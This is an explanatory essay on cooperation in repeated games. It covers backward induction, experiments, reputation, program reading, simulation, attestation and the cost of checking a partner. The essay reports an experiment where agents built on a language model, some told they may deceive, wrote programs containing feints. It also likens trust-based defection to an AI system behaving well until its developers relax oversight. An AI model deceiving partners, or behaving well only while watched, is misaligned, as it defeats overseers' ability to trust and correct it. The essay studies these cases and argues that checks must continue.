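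Their question is close to the one Wärneryd thinks Rose needs to ask, which is what Bill plans to do against a cooperator. But the answer doesn't distinguish conditional cooperators from programs that always cooperate, or show how a program treats defectors. Scrambled names are also a mild disguise, since a programmer who wanted to fool a reader would change the program's logic as well.

The researchers then had agents, all based on the model Kimi K2, write programs to play two games. In each of ten stages, two agents wrote programs that played a game for ten rounds. Before writing, each agent could study its opponent's program from the previous stage, and the programs could read each other's current code. One game was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains one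 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two points when the opponent takes a coin of that colour.

Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff. Honest agents had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, while deceptive agents could deceive wherever it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report average payoffs rather than a rate of cooperation. All three types did best against the honest agents, who lost some payoff to the other two types, but not much. The deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents.

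Another language model, GPT-4o, classified each program's purpose. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote feints, meaning code that seemed designed to mislead. The honest agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' tricks, and sometimes copied their methods. Because a model made these judgements, they are a better guide to differences between the agents than to exact counts.

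The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler over time and came to resemble tit for tat, responding to past moves instead of inspecting the other program. This was sensible, because each pair played a hundred rounds in all. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how well these agents would do in a single round, where the opponent's code would be their only evidence.

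In a simulation where more successful types became more common, plain payoff maximizers took over the population in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either honest or deceptive agents, so readable code was not enough to eliminate deception. These labels describe the agents' instructions, not their moves, and two agents allowed to deceive may still cooperate if neither finds a trick that raises its payoff.

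## What repeated play still requires one to know

The programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment came to rely on past moves and largely stopped reading each other's code. Rose can likewise rely on Bill's past moves, without examining how he decides, if she can predict his next move from them well enough. How well she can predict it depends partly on whether they know when their dealings will end.

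### When both players know the last round

Suppose Rose and Bill will meet for exactly ten weeks. Backward induction leads them to keep their caps every week, but the further back it goes, the more they have to know about each other. In week ten, Rose only has to be rational to keep hers. In week nine, she also has to know that Bill is rational, and in week eight, that he knows she is. By week one, the chain is nine steps long. If it holds, they get 10 points each over the ten weeks instead of the 20 they would have got by swapping every week, so being surer of each other's rationality makes them worse off.

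The argument also assumes that the players would keep these beliefs whatever happened. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, after a long run of swaps each player must still expect the other to defect next, despite never having seen the other defect.

Backward induction can give odd results, as in the centipede game. Two players take turns removing one or two dollar bills from a stack, and the game ends when someone takes two or the stack runs out. With 100 bills, they could each end up with $50 by always taking one. But backward induction implies that the first player should take two on the first turn, which ends the game with $98 unclaimed and nothing for the other player. Real players rarely do this.

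*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt about the other player's strategy can restore cooperation. A two-week version of the caps game illustrates the idea. Rose thinks that Bill plays tit for tat with probability μ and otherwise always keeps. She will keep in the second week because nothing comes after it. Giving in the first week loses her 1 point whatever he does. But if he plays tit for tat, he will respond by giving in the second week, and she will get 3 instead of 1. Her average gain in the second week is 2μ, so she should give in the first week if μ is above 1/2.

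Adding more weeks to this example doesn't lower the threshold, because Rose can still keep first and make amends if Bill gave. Against tit for tat, this earns her only 1 point less than opening with a gift. Against grim trigger, she can't make amends, so the threshold falls to 1/N over N weeks. Over a hundred weeks, a one per cent chance that Bill is playing grim trigger is enough for her to break even by giving first.

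Kreps and colleagues' result is stronger, because their alternative to tit for tat is a rational player who can imitate it. Suppose Bill is rational but Rose thinks he might play tit for tat. The first time he departs from tit for tat, she learns that he is rational. Backward induction then applies to the remaining weeks, and both keep until the end. With many weeks left, he would be giving up many swaps for one extra cap, so he copies tit for tat.

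Rose can protect herself by giving until Bill first keeps, then keeping for good. Compared with mutual defection, she loses at most 1 point if he is rational and gains 1 point a week if he plays tit for tat. If μ is the probability that he plays tit for tat, her expected gain with n weeks left is at least μn − 1 points. At μ = 1/20, this is positive once n exceeds 20. A longer series therefore requires less doubt about Bill's rationality.

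Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the length of the series. With the caps payoffs, in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, nobody defects while more than 3 + 8/μ weeks remain. If μ is 0.1, that is 83 weeks, so the result doesn't guarantee any cooperation between people who will meet for only a year. But the limit is loose. If μ were 1, it would allow defections in the last eleven weeks, although Rose would defect only in the last one.

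Rose and Bill can cooperate even if she knows that he is rational and not committed to tit for tat, provided he isn't sure that she knows. He copies tit for tat hoping to fool her, and she plays along because she benefits too. The same happens if he knows that she knows, but she isn't sure that he does. Cooperation lasts until near the end as long as one of them is unsure at some level, so that the truth about Bill isn't common knowledge.

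Suspecting that a partner will return like for like supports cooperation better than suspecting that the partner has kinder preferences. If Rose suspects that Bill prefers a fair swap to two caps, and everyone knows that Rose herself does not have this preference, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. If each suspects the other of having this preference, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but cooperation is not guaranteed.

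Players can also be unsure when the series will end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible when the number of rounds is very slightly short of common knowledge. This helps explain why a shopkeeper and a customer can cooperate even though they know they can't do business more than a trillion times. Backward induction could start from that limit, but to use it they would need to agree on the day when the future stops mattering enough to sustain cooperation, and each would need to know that the other had worked it out.

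Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested Kreps and colleagues' model in the laboratory and found it predicted behaviour well. Other experiments suggest that people respond to a known end, but less than backward induction implies. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, report that cooperation typically collapses near the end of a series of known length. In one prisoner's dilemma experiment, people also cooperated less from the start when they knew the length than when it was random with the same average.

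### What the partner is going to play

Even without a known last round, Rose needs some belief about Bill's strategy before she has seen him play.

How confident she has to be depends on δ. If Bill either plays grim trigger or always keeps, opening with a gift beats always keeping when the chance that he plays grim trigger is above (1 − δ)/δ, the same threshold as for tit for tat. At δ = 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but she needs to be 67 per cent sure that he plays grim trigger. An even chance is enough only when δ reaches 2/3. Game theorists then call cooperation risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the two strategies equally likely.

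Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 laboratory studies with 2,415 participants, including a few one-shot games for comparison. In most studies, people played a series of random length with one partner, then another with a different partner, and so on. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round.

| | First series | Seventh series | Fifteenth series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
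| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

A high enough δ makes cooperation possible, but only about half of people then cooperate. Even risk dominance doesn't ensure a high rate of cooperation. Cooperation was risk-dominant under all three sets of payoffs that researchers tried with δ at 0.9, yet the share of people who cooperated in the first round of the seventh series ranged from 30 to 87 per cent. The share was high only where cooperating made sense even for people with serious doubts about their partners.

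People seem to form these expectations from experience. Someone whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to open that way with the next one. Two similar groups could therefore end up behaving quite differently if one happened to start with a few more cooperators.

Three simple strategies (always defecting, tit for tat and grim trigger) accounted for the majority of play in 15 of the 17 experimental conditions where researchers had identified people's strategies. That narrows down what Rose might face, but tit for tat and grim trigger look the same until somebody defects, so she could swap caps with Bill for years without learning whether he would forgive a mistake.

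Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the uncertainty about the partner. They told 100 students that they were playing against a computer program that used grim trigger, and tested their understanding of it. Given the experiment's payoffs, the best policy was to cooperate in every round if δ was above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it was below.

Opening cooperation rose from 9.5 per cent at δ = 0.1 to 76 per cent at δ = 0.7. When people play other people at the same values of δ, Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply that it rises from about 46 to 56 per cent among beginners, and from 16 to 63 per cent after 25 series. Uncertainty about the partner's strategy therefore seems to account for a good part of people's failure to cooperate with each other.

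Only two of the 100 students followed the best policy throughout, and 52 cooperated at least once after defecting themselves, even though the program was then certain to defect. Others started by cooperating and then defected, apparently because they were trying to guess the last round. Students who did well on a test of careful reasoning were more prone to this. A random ending is supposed to rule out backward induction, but it can't do that if players think they can predict the last round.

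### Mistakes and misread moves

So far, each player has made the intended move and the other has seen it correctly. Suppose Rose and Bill both play tit for tat, but each makes the wrong move one time in a hundred. After a single slip, they take turns giving while the other keeps. Another slip may restore cooperation, or it may leave them both keeping until the next slip. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, and each player averages 1.5 points a week instead of 2. If they slip one time in a thousand, the long-run average is the same but takes longer to reach.

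Grim trigger does worse because a single slip ends cooperation permanently. If each player slips 1% of the time, cooperation lasts about 50 weeks on average.

One remedy is to forgive some defections. Suppose Bill always answers a gift with a gift, and also gives with probability f after Rose has kept. If f is 1/2, two players who follow this rule but slip one time in a hundred average about 1.98 points a week. But if Rose always keeps, she gets 3 when Bill forgives and 1 when he doesn't, for an average of 1 + 2f. When f is above 1/2, she therefore does better by exploiting him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Molander's general formula for the most generous safe rule, which also yields 1/2 for the caps game.

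Under another rule, called win-stay, lose-shift, a player gives after any week in which both players made the same move and keeps after any week in which their moves differed. If Rose slips while both are using it, both keep the following week and both give the week after. But in the caps game, a deliberate defection earns her 3 and then 1. That is the same total as two swaps, but more of it comes in the first week, so she should cheat if she discounts later payoffs at all. The rule did well in computer simulations, but Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people hardly ever used it.

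Noise also makes a longer memory more useful. In a tournament like Axelrod's, but in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of being altered, tit for tat came sixth of 21, behind two versions of DOWNING. DOWNING bases its choices on its partner's whole history, so one stray move has little effect on it. When moves are unreliable, Rose has to learn more about Bill's underlying strategy than she can from his last move.

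Cooperation is even harder to sustain when the players see different things. Suppose Bill posts his cap and it gets lost. Rose thinks he kept it, so she keeps hers the next week, which looks to Bill like an unprovoked defection. If both had known about the loss, they could have agreed to ignore it.

Punishment raises a further difficulty in such cases. If Rose is confident that Bill is following a cooperative strategy, she should blame the post when her letterbox is empty, and she would rather overlook the loss than start a quarrel. But if Bill knows that she will always overlook it, he can keep his cap and blame the post himself. To deter this, she has to be willing to punish him even when she believes he is probably innocent.

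In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) reports that a version of the folk theorem holds even when each player's observations are private and imperfect, provided the players are patient enough and their observations carry enough statistical information about what the others did. The strategies that achieve this are much more complicated than tit for tat, and it is hard to imagine two people arriving at them independently.

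### When the stakes change

A partner's past cooperation also depended on what was at stake at the time. At δ = 0.9, if Bill cheats a partner who plays grim trigger, he gains 1 point and loses 9 points of future gains. If the caps are worth ten times as much one week, he gains 10 points by cheating that week and still loses only 9. He may then cheat after years of perfect behavior, without any change in his character or strategy.

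The natural precaution is to begin with small deals and move to larger ones. But a cheat loses little by behaving well while the stakes are small, and has more reason to do so if a large deal is coming. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) used an experiment to test whether the benefit of starting small outweighs this weakness.

In one experiment, 110 students played 20 two-round games, each with a new partner. In each round, a player could take some points or give the partner three times as many. The amounts a player could take in the two rounds always added up to 10, but the split varied. For example, a player might choose between taking 4 and giving 12 in the first round, then between taking 6 and giving 18 in the second.

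| Points a player could take in round two (out of 10) | Cooperated in round one | Cooperated in round two | Average earnings per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 3 | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 5 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 6 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 7 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 9 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Pairs could earn between 20 and 60 points. They did best when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. Starting with a smaller round therefore helped, unless it was much smaller. When the first round was worth a ninth of the second, most people cooperated in the first and then defected in the second.

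In the games with something at stake in both rounds, 232 pairs cooperated fully in the first round. Of these, only 26 did so again in the second, while in 127 both players defected. Experience also made people warier, and in the last ten games cooperation in the second round fell to 11 per cent overall.

The second round was always the last, so these players had no later deals to protect, and each point was worth only a few cents. In a longer relationship, Rose could raise the stakes gradually, so that Bill always had more to lose from future deals than he could gain from cheating on the present one. But she shouldn't treat a run of small honest deals as evidence about a large final one. She can learn much from a first deal only if it is big enough to tempt a cheat.

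### When the partner keeps changing

All of this assumes that Rose and Bill keep dealing with each other. In a town where people swap caps with someone different each week, Bill could cheat Rose and perhaps not meet her again for years.

If people recognise one another, each pair can run its own grim trigger. Suppose people in a group of N are paired at random each week, so that any two of them meet once every N − 1 weeks on average. With the caps payoffs, the threat of losing one partner deters cheating only if δ/[(1 − δ)(N − 1)] is at least 1. The group can therefore have up to ten people at δ = 0.9 and up to a hundred at δ = 0.99.

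The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that cooperation is possible even among people who can't recognise one another. His players use contagion strategies, in which each player gives until a partner keeps, and from then on keeps against everybody. If Bill cheats Rose, she cheats her next partner, who cheats the next, and the defection eventually gets back to Bill, so he won't start it if he is patient enough. The number of defectors roughly doubles each week at first, so defection takes about ten weeks to spread through much of a town of a thousand people and about twenty in a city of a million.

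People in such a town don't need to know anything about their partners. This is the most extreme version of the claim that one can trust an opaque partner. But they all have to be confident about the whole population, because a single slip is enough to start the contagion. In a later version by the economist Glenn Ellison, cooperation can restart from time to time and can survive rare mistakes in a group of fixed size.

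Cooperation in a large anonymous population can't survive a few people who always defect. Wolitzky describes his work with Takuo Sugaya in which each player has a small, independent chance of being such a person. If the population is large enough, average payoffs fall almost to the level of mutual defection in every equilibrium and for every value of δ. If one person in a hundred always defects, a town of a thousand will have about ten such people. If Rose becomes the eleventh, others will treat her almost the same as before, so she has no reason to cooperate.

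When any two people meet too rarely to rely on their own dealings, patient players can still cooperate if partners can tell each other, before they play, what they have heard about everyone else. This gossip works because the information each person receives grows with the population, as does the amount they need to keep track of. Recognising faces is not enough, nor is learning the latest moves of a fixed number of people chosen at random.

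Online marketplaces do something similar with ratings. A buyer on eBay may never deal with a particular seller again, but can warn the seller's future customers by leaving a bad rating. The record must meet conditions that Rose's own memory meets automatically, such as honesty. When eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other, some sellers retaliated against bad ratings by giving bad ones back, so buyers had reason to stay silent. In 2008, eBay changed the system so that only sellers get rated.

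The record must also stay attached to the person. A seller who can open a new account under another name can leave a bad record behind. Communities can discourage this by giving newcomers worse terms until they have built up a record, although honest newcomers then get worse terms too.

Finally, a list of past acts may leave out why someone did them. Suppose Bill has cheated several people, and Rose keeps her cap when she meets him. If the record shows only that she kept it, her next partner may take her for a cheat and keep his own. She might then give Bill her cap to protect her record, and he would go unpunished. To avoid this mistake, her next partner must also know at least that Bill was in bad standing when she met him.

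## What it costs to check how a partner decides

So far, Rose has learned about Bill for free. In practice, asking around about him would take an afternoon, and hiring someone to read his program would cost money. She may have to spend time or money to learn what kind of partner he is, to make sure that the program he shows her is the one that will act, and to find out what he did.

### When a check is worth its price

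Suppose Rose will meet Bill only once. A share r of the people she might meet are conditional cooperators who can see what she will do, and the rest always keep. For c points, she can find out which kind Bill is before she plays. She has three options:

- Keep her cap without checking. Bill keeps his too, whichever kind he is, so she gets 1.
- Give her cap without checking. She gets 2 from a conditional cooperator and 0 from a defector, or 2r on average.
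- Check, then give to a conditional cooperator and keep against a defector. She averages 2r + (1 − r) − c, or 1 + r − c.

Checking is better than keeping if c is below r, and better than giving blindly if c is below 1 − r. Here is what she expects if a check costs 0.2 points.

| Share of conditional cooperators (r) | Keeps without checking | Gives without checking | Checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
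| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

A check usually just confirms that a player can't swap when cooperators are rare, or confirms what she would have assumed anyway when they are common. It is worth at most half a point to her, and worth that much only if half the people she might meet cooperate.

If cooperators also lose points by checking what others are like, some defectors can survive. Suppose anyone who checks a partner loses 0.2 points. Once more than 80 per cent of people are cooperators, they score higher if they stop checking and give to everyone. A defector then gets 3 points from nearly everybody, while cooperators get at most 2, so defectors multiply until checking is worthwhile again.

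Everyone earns 1.6 points when half the population checks, 30 per cent give without checking and 20 per cent defect. If checking takes 0.05 points off the checker's score, the shares are 50, 45 and 5 per cent. A smaller deduction therefore means fewer defectors, but not more checking. If people copy whoever earns more, small departures from this balance grow until everybody defects.

### Frank's model of scrutiny

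In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) formally modelled his idea that a visible conscience can benefit its owner. A Japanese-language review, *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野, 2021), works through the model with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Subtracting one point from each gives the caps payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and on that scale looking closely at other people costs 0.25 points.

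Everyone gives off some sign of honesty, such as a tone of voice, which we can treat as a score. Honest people score between 1 and 5, averaging 3, and dishonest people score between 0 and 4, averaging 2. About 14 per cent of honest people score above 4, which proves they are honest. People who pay to see others' scores pair up with those whose scores are close to their own. Anyone can instead choose a limited deal that needs no trust and earns 1 point, the same as mutual defection.

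If honest people are very rare, those with scores above 4 can still find one another and earn 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 points each. Everyone else gets 1, so honesty spreads. If nearly everybody is honest, people stop checking their partners, because a random partner is almost as good as a chosen one. If a share h of people are honest, an honest person who doesn't check averages 2h points, which is at least 1.75 once h reaches 0.875. Dishonest people then get 3 points from most of their partners, and dishonesty spreads.

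In between, there is a stable mix in which both kinds do equally well. 鵜野 estimates that between 48 and 62.5 per cent of people in that mix are honest.

In the earlier example, Rose would stop paying 0.25 for a check once 75 per cent of people cooperated. People in Frank's model keep checking until the honest share reaches 87.5 per cent, because they can use what they see to find an honest partner, whereas Rose could only turn a cheat away.

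The stable mix contains a larger share of honest people when checking a partner has a cost than when it is free. The cost makes people stick to partners who show clearer signs of honesty, which hurts dishonest people more because their signs are usually weaker. The exact shares depend on how much the signs shown by honest and dishonest people overlap, and the model assumes that dishonest people can't learn to show clearer ones.

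### Working out what a program will do

No method can work out what every program will do, though Rose might expect a program to be easier to judge than a face because its text determines its behaviour. Suppose a tool could read any program and always predict correctly whether it would give. Bill could write a program that runs the tool on its own text and then does the opposite, so that it keeps whenever the tool predicts it will give, and vice versa. The tool would be wrong about Bill's program, so no such tool can exist. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

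Some programs are still easy to judge, such as a one-line program that always gives. Rose can also refuse to give to programs she can't follow, so Bill has a reason to write a simple one.

As Duclaux and colleagues define it, DupocBot, the practical version of FairBot, limits its computation by considering only proofs of at most k characters. If the shortest proof that its partner will cooperate is even one character longer, DupocBot defects against a partner that would have cooperated. It may miss out on mutual cooperation this way, but a program that cooperates unless it can prove defection risks more, because a defector can exploit it if the proof of defection is too long.

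The search grows rapidly as the limit rises. If it tries every possible text, and proofs are written in a two-symbol alphabet, raising the limit by ten characters gives it about a thousand times as many texts to try. Bill can save Rose this work by finding the proof himself and sending it with his program. Checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one, and he has a reason to send it if she will otherwise keep her cap.

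Sometimes a program also has to prove that a search will fail. DupocBot, for example, must do this to show that it would defect against a constant defector. The obvious method is to check every text up to the search's limit and show that none is a valid proof. With two symbols and a limit of 100 characters, there are more than 10³⁰ texts to rule out, and a proof that lists them all is far too long for a program with the same limit to find. Unless there is a shortcut, proving that a search fails may therefore take much more work than running it.

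### Paying to simulate a partner

Rose can avoid proofs by running Bill's program, but that may cost money too. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting a company called Bobble manage it with an AI system. If she does and Bobble cooperates, each gains $25,000. If Bobble defects, it takes all her savings, so she loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she walks away, neither gains anything. Without simulation, Bobble would defect so often that Alice walks away.

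Bobble then shares enough of its code for Alice to hire a programmer, who can run the system and find out what it will do. This costs her $7,000. If Bobble were always honest, she would save the money, and if she never simulated, Bobble would always defect. In the equilibrium where they do business, both therefore randomise:

- Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. A simulation then saves Alice 7 per cent of $100,000 on average, which is exactly what it costs.
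- Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise invests without looking. If Bobble defects, it gets $150,000 one time in six. That averages $25,000, the same as it gets by cooperating.

In another equilibrium, Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating. The table shows the same reasoning applied to the business equilibrium at other prices.

| Price of a simulation | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice expects | Bobble expects |
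|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |

If simulating Bobble costs more than $20,000, Alice does better to walk away. Below that, a lower price changes how often Bobble defects, but not how often Alice simulates. She has to simulate just often enough to make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the price doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs.

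Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust of the player who can be simulated. If simulation reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount, these games have an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation.

The prisoner's dilemma isn't one of these games. The researchers assume that a player who simulates always makes the best reply to what she sees. Unlike Alice, whose best reply depends on what Bobble will do, Rose does best to keep her cap whatever Bill's program does, so she gains nothing from simulating it. Oesterheld's simulation program avoids this problem because its owner commits in advance to copying the simulated move.

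Simulation can make both players worse off. Suppose two partners start a business, and the first protects the profits with a four-letter password. The second could guess it and steal the money, but a wrong guess means jail, so without simulation they don't try. If the second partner can cheaply simulate the first choosing a password, the theft becomes easy. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business. In another example, both players gain only if simulation has a moderate cost. Either player can refuse the deal, which is unfair to one if nobody simulates and unfair to the other if simulation is free.

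### Making sure that the program shown is the one that acts

These results assume that Alice simulates the same system that will handle her money. As Kovařík and colleagues point out, Bobble might give her fake code, or change the code after sharing it. Likewise, Bill could send Rose a copy of FairBot and then run a program that always keeps. She would learn only what FairBot would do, however carefully she read the copy. Because Rose cannot detect this deviation, there is no pure equilibrium in which they cooperate.

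So Rose needs a guarantee that the text she reads will determine Bill's move. Both players could send their programs to someone they trust, who runs them and carries out the moves. But if they can find such a person, they could instead hand over their caps and ask for them to be swapped. This would be worth up to 1 point to each of them, and neither would need to read any code. Programs are more useful for things that nobody else can hold, such as a promise not to undercut a competitor.

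Another option is technical attestation, in which a computer gives evidence of what it is running. Some processors contain a secret key that the manufacturer put there. If Bill's computer has one, attestation works roughly like this:

1. Rose sends the computer a random number that she has never used before.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. This is a short string that would almost certainly be different if anyone had changed a single character of the program.
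3. The processor uses its secret key to sign the fingerprint together with Rose's number.
4. Rose checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer, and compares the fingerprint with that of the code she read.

The random number stops Bill from reusing an old answer. But Rose now has to trust the manufacturer and believe that nobody has extracted the key. Bill could also switch programs after she has checked, so the attestation has to cover the moment the program makes its move, and he must be unable to overrule that move.

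Imperfect attestation can deter Bill. In the caps game, a 50 per cent chance of catching him is enough, as it is with a single test of his program.

If Rose has to pay for each attestation, she faces the same problem as Alice, because there is no point in paying to check a partner who never cheats. It helps if many people can share the cost. An auditor could examine a company's code once, and a million customers could then check only that the company was still running it. This would also help the company keep its trade secrets, since only the auditor would need to read the code.

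### Checking only some of a partner's acts

If Rose and Bill meet every week, she doesn't have to check everything he does. Suppose Bill can cheat by sending a white cap dyed blue, and Rose can tell only by spending an evening examining the cloth. She plays grim trigger and examines a cap with probability q each week. Bill can't tell which caps she will examine.

Cheating once gains him 1 point this week. With probability q she finds out, and from next week he gets 1 point a week instead of 2. That loss is worth δ/(1 − δ) points, so cheating isn't worthwhile if qδ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which is the same as

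q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

Cheating every week until Rose notices would do no better. With other payoffs, the right-hand side is multiplied by (T − R)/(R − P). The table shows how often Rose has to check in the caps game, and how many points she loses by checking if each check takes half a point.

| δ | Share of caps she must examine | Average cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All of them | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 in 3 | 0.17 |
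| 0.9 | 1 in 9 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 99 | 0.005 |

A successful swap earns her 1 point a week more than mutual defection, so the loss is small if she cares enough about future weeks.

However, if the threat of a check stops Bill from cheating, every cap that Rose examines is genuine and she has wasted her evening. She would do better to stop checking, and Bill can't see whether she has. If he realises this, he will start sending her dyed caps.

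Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2008), in *The folk theorem for repeated games with observation costs*, studied a model in which players can pay each period to see exactly what the others did in the previous period. Players who don't pay get only imperfect private signals, and nobody can see whether anyone else has paid. They point out that trigger strategies don't work here because those strategies don't give players a reason to look.

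Bill could give Rose a reason to check by occasionally sending a dyed cap and expecting both of them to keep their caps for a few weeks afterwards. If Rose misses the dye, she will give him her cap the following week and get nothing back. Examining the cap straight away saves her that 1 point, which is worth 0.9 points today if δ is 0.9. If a check reduces her payoff by 0.05 points, she has reason to examine a cap when the chance that it is dyed is at least 5.6 per cent, or about one in eighteen.

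Bill is willing to randomise like this if she checks just often enough to make him indifferent between cheating and not cheating. The punishment also has to end, or his occasional cheating would soon stop the swaps for good. The players therefore need more complicated strategies than grim trigger, and they lose some of the gains from cooperation.

These losses need not be large. *Repeated games with observation costs* (2003) gives a condition under which players can get close to a given pair of payoffs when observation costs are low enough, and applies it to a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in an earlier version of their 2008 paper, prove that the folk theorem holds for finite games that meet a standard technical condition, however high the observation costs. This result is less surprising if the players are very patient, since they can spread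 the cost of an occasional check over many rounds.

### Trust as a decision not to check

Han, Perret and Powers (2021), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, treat trust as a way to save on checking. In their model, people trust a partner when they stop paying to verify what the partner did. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought people use trust to simplify dealings that would otherwise be too complicated to reason through. One example is buying from an automated sales assistant, where it is hard to tell whether a recommendation was honest.

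They compare five strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

- Always give, without ever checking.
- Always keep, without ever checking.
- Tit for tat, which has to check in every round.
- Trust-based cooperation, which starts as tit for tat. Once the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the strategy gives in each round and checks only one time in four, on average. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit for tat for good.
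- Trust-based defection, which behaves well until it has earned its partner's trust and then always keeps.

The caps game adds one point to each of their payoffs. The players meet for 50 rounds on average, and each check normally lowers a player's payoff by 0.25 points. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 1.75 points a round because they check every round. Two trust-based cooperators each earn 1.93 because they check only about 15 times in 50 rounds.

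The researchers modeled a population of 100 players who tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally try a strategy at random. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when a check cost up to about 0.3 points. Tit for tat also did well when checks were free, but it quickly became rarer as the cost rose. When checks were expensive, most players always defected. Even then, players cooperated more than in a population without the two trust-based strategies.

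In games of about 20 rounds, trust-based cooperation did best when the stakes were moderate. When the payoffs were a tenth of their normal size, checking cost too much for what there was to gain, and constant defection was the most common strategy. When they were a thousand times their normal size, trust-based defection took over, because cheating a trusting partner even briefly was so profitable. In longer games, trust-based cooperation succeeded over a wider range of stakes.

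Players also have to decide how often to check a partner they already trust. The table uses the formulas from Han and colleagues to compare two rates of checking, with payoffs per round on the caps scale.

| | Checks 1 round in 4 | Checks 1 round in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trust-based cooperators earn | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| A trust-based defector earns from a trust-based cooperator | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| If half the population is of each kind, cooperators average | 1.34 | 1.23 |
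| If half the population is of each kind, defectors average | 1.12 | 1.47 |

Checking one round in 25 is enough to deter a single defector in a population of trust-based cooperators, since 1.90 is less than 1.98. But if defectors are already common, they do better than cooperators who check this rarely. This fits the researchers' finding that very trusting players often lose out, and that the presence of such players can reduce cooperation when checks reduce a player's payoff only slightly. The model puts trust at a disadvantage by assuming that trust-based defectors know exactly when their partners will start to trust them.

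*The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to other games and to players who make mistakes. Trust-based strategies were common in all the types of game studied, but they increased cooperation most when the temptation to defect was strong. They made little difference in stag hunts without mistakes. In those games, strategies that respond to the partner's moves help cooperation get started, but players who always cooperate can then take over, and they lose no payoff to checking.

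In the prisoner's dilemma, the trust-based strategies increased cooperation most when players made the wrong move by mistake 2 or 3 per cent of the time. A player who rarely checks misses most of a partner's mistakes, and so avoids the cycles of retaliation that mistakes cause under tit for tat. Trust also increased cooperation in stag hunts once players made mistakes.

Perret and colleagues suggest measuring trust by how often someone declines to pay for a check. This separates trust from cooperation, whereas in the standard trust game, sending money is both the measure of trust and the cooperative move. The new measure works for both people and machines because it doesn't require looking inside them. But a player who always defects has no reason to check either, and would appear perfectly trusting. The measure therefore makes sense only for players who would change their behaviour if they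 caught a partner cheating.

They also compare trust-based defection to an AI system behaving well until its developers relax their oversight. The comparison shows why some checks have to continue after a partner has built up a good record.

Neither study explains why players would keep making those checks. Both fix the rate of checking in advance, and Perret and colleagues leave an evolving rate to later work. In a population of only trust-based cooperators, someone who checks one round in 25 earns 1.98 points, while someone who checks one in four earns 1.93. If people copied the higher earners, they would gradually check less, until trust-based defectors could do well again.
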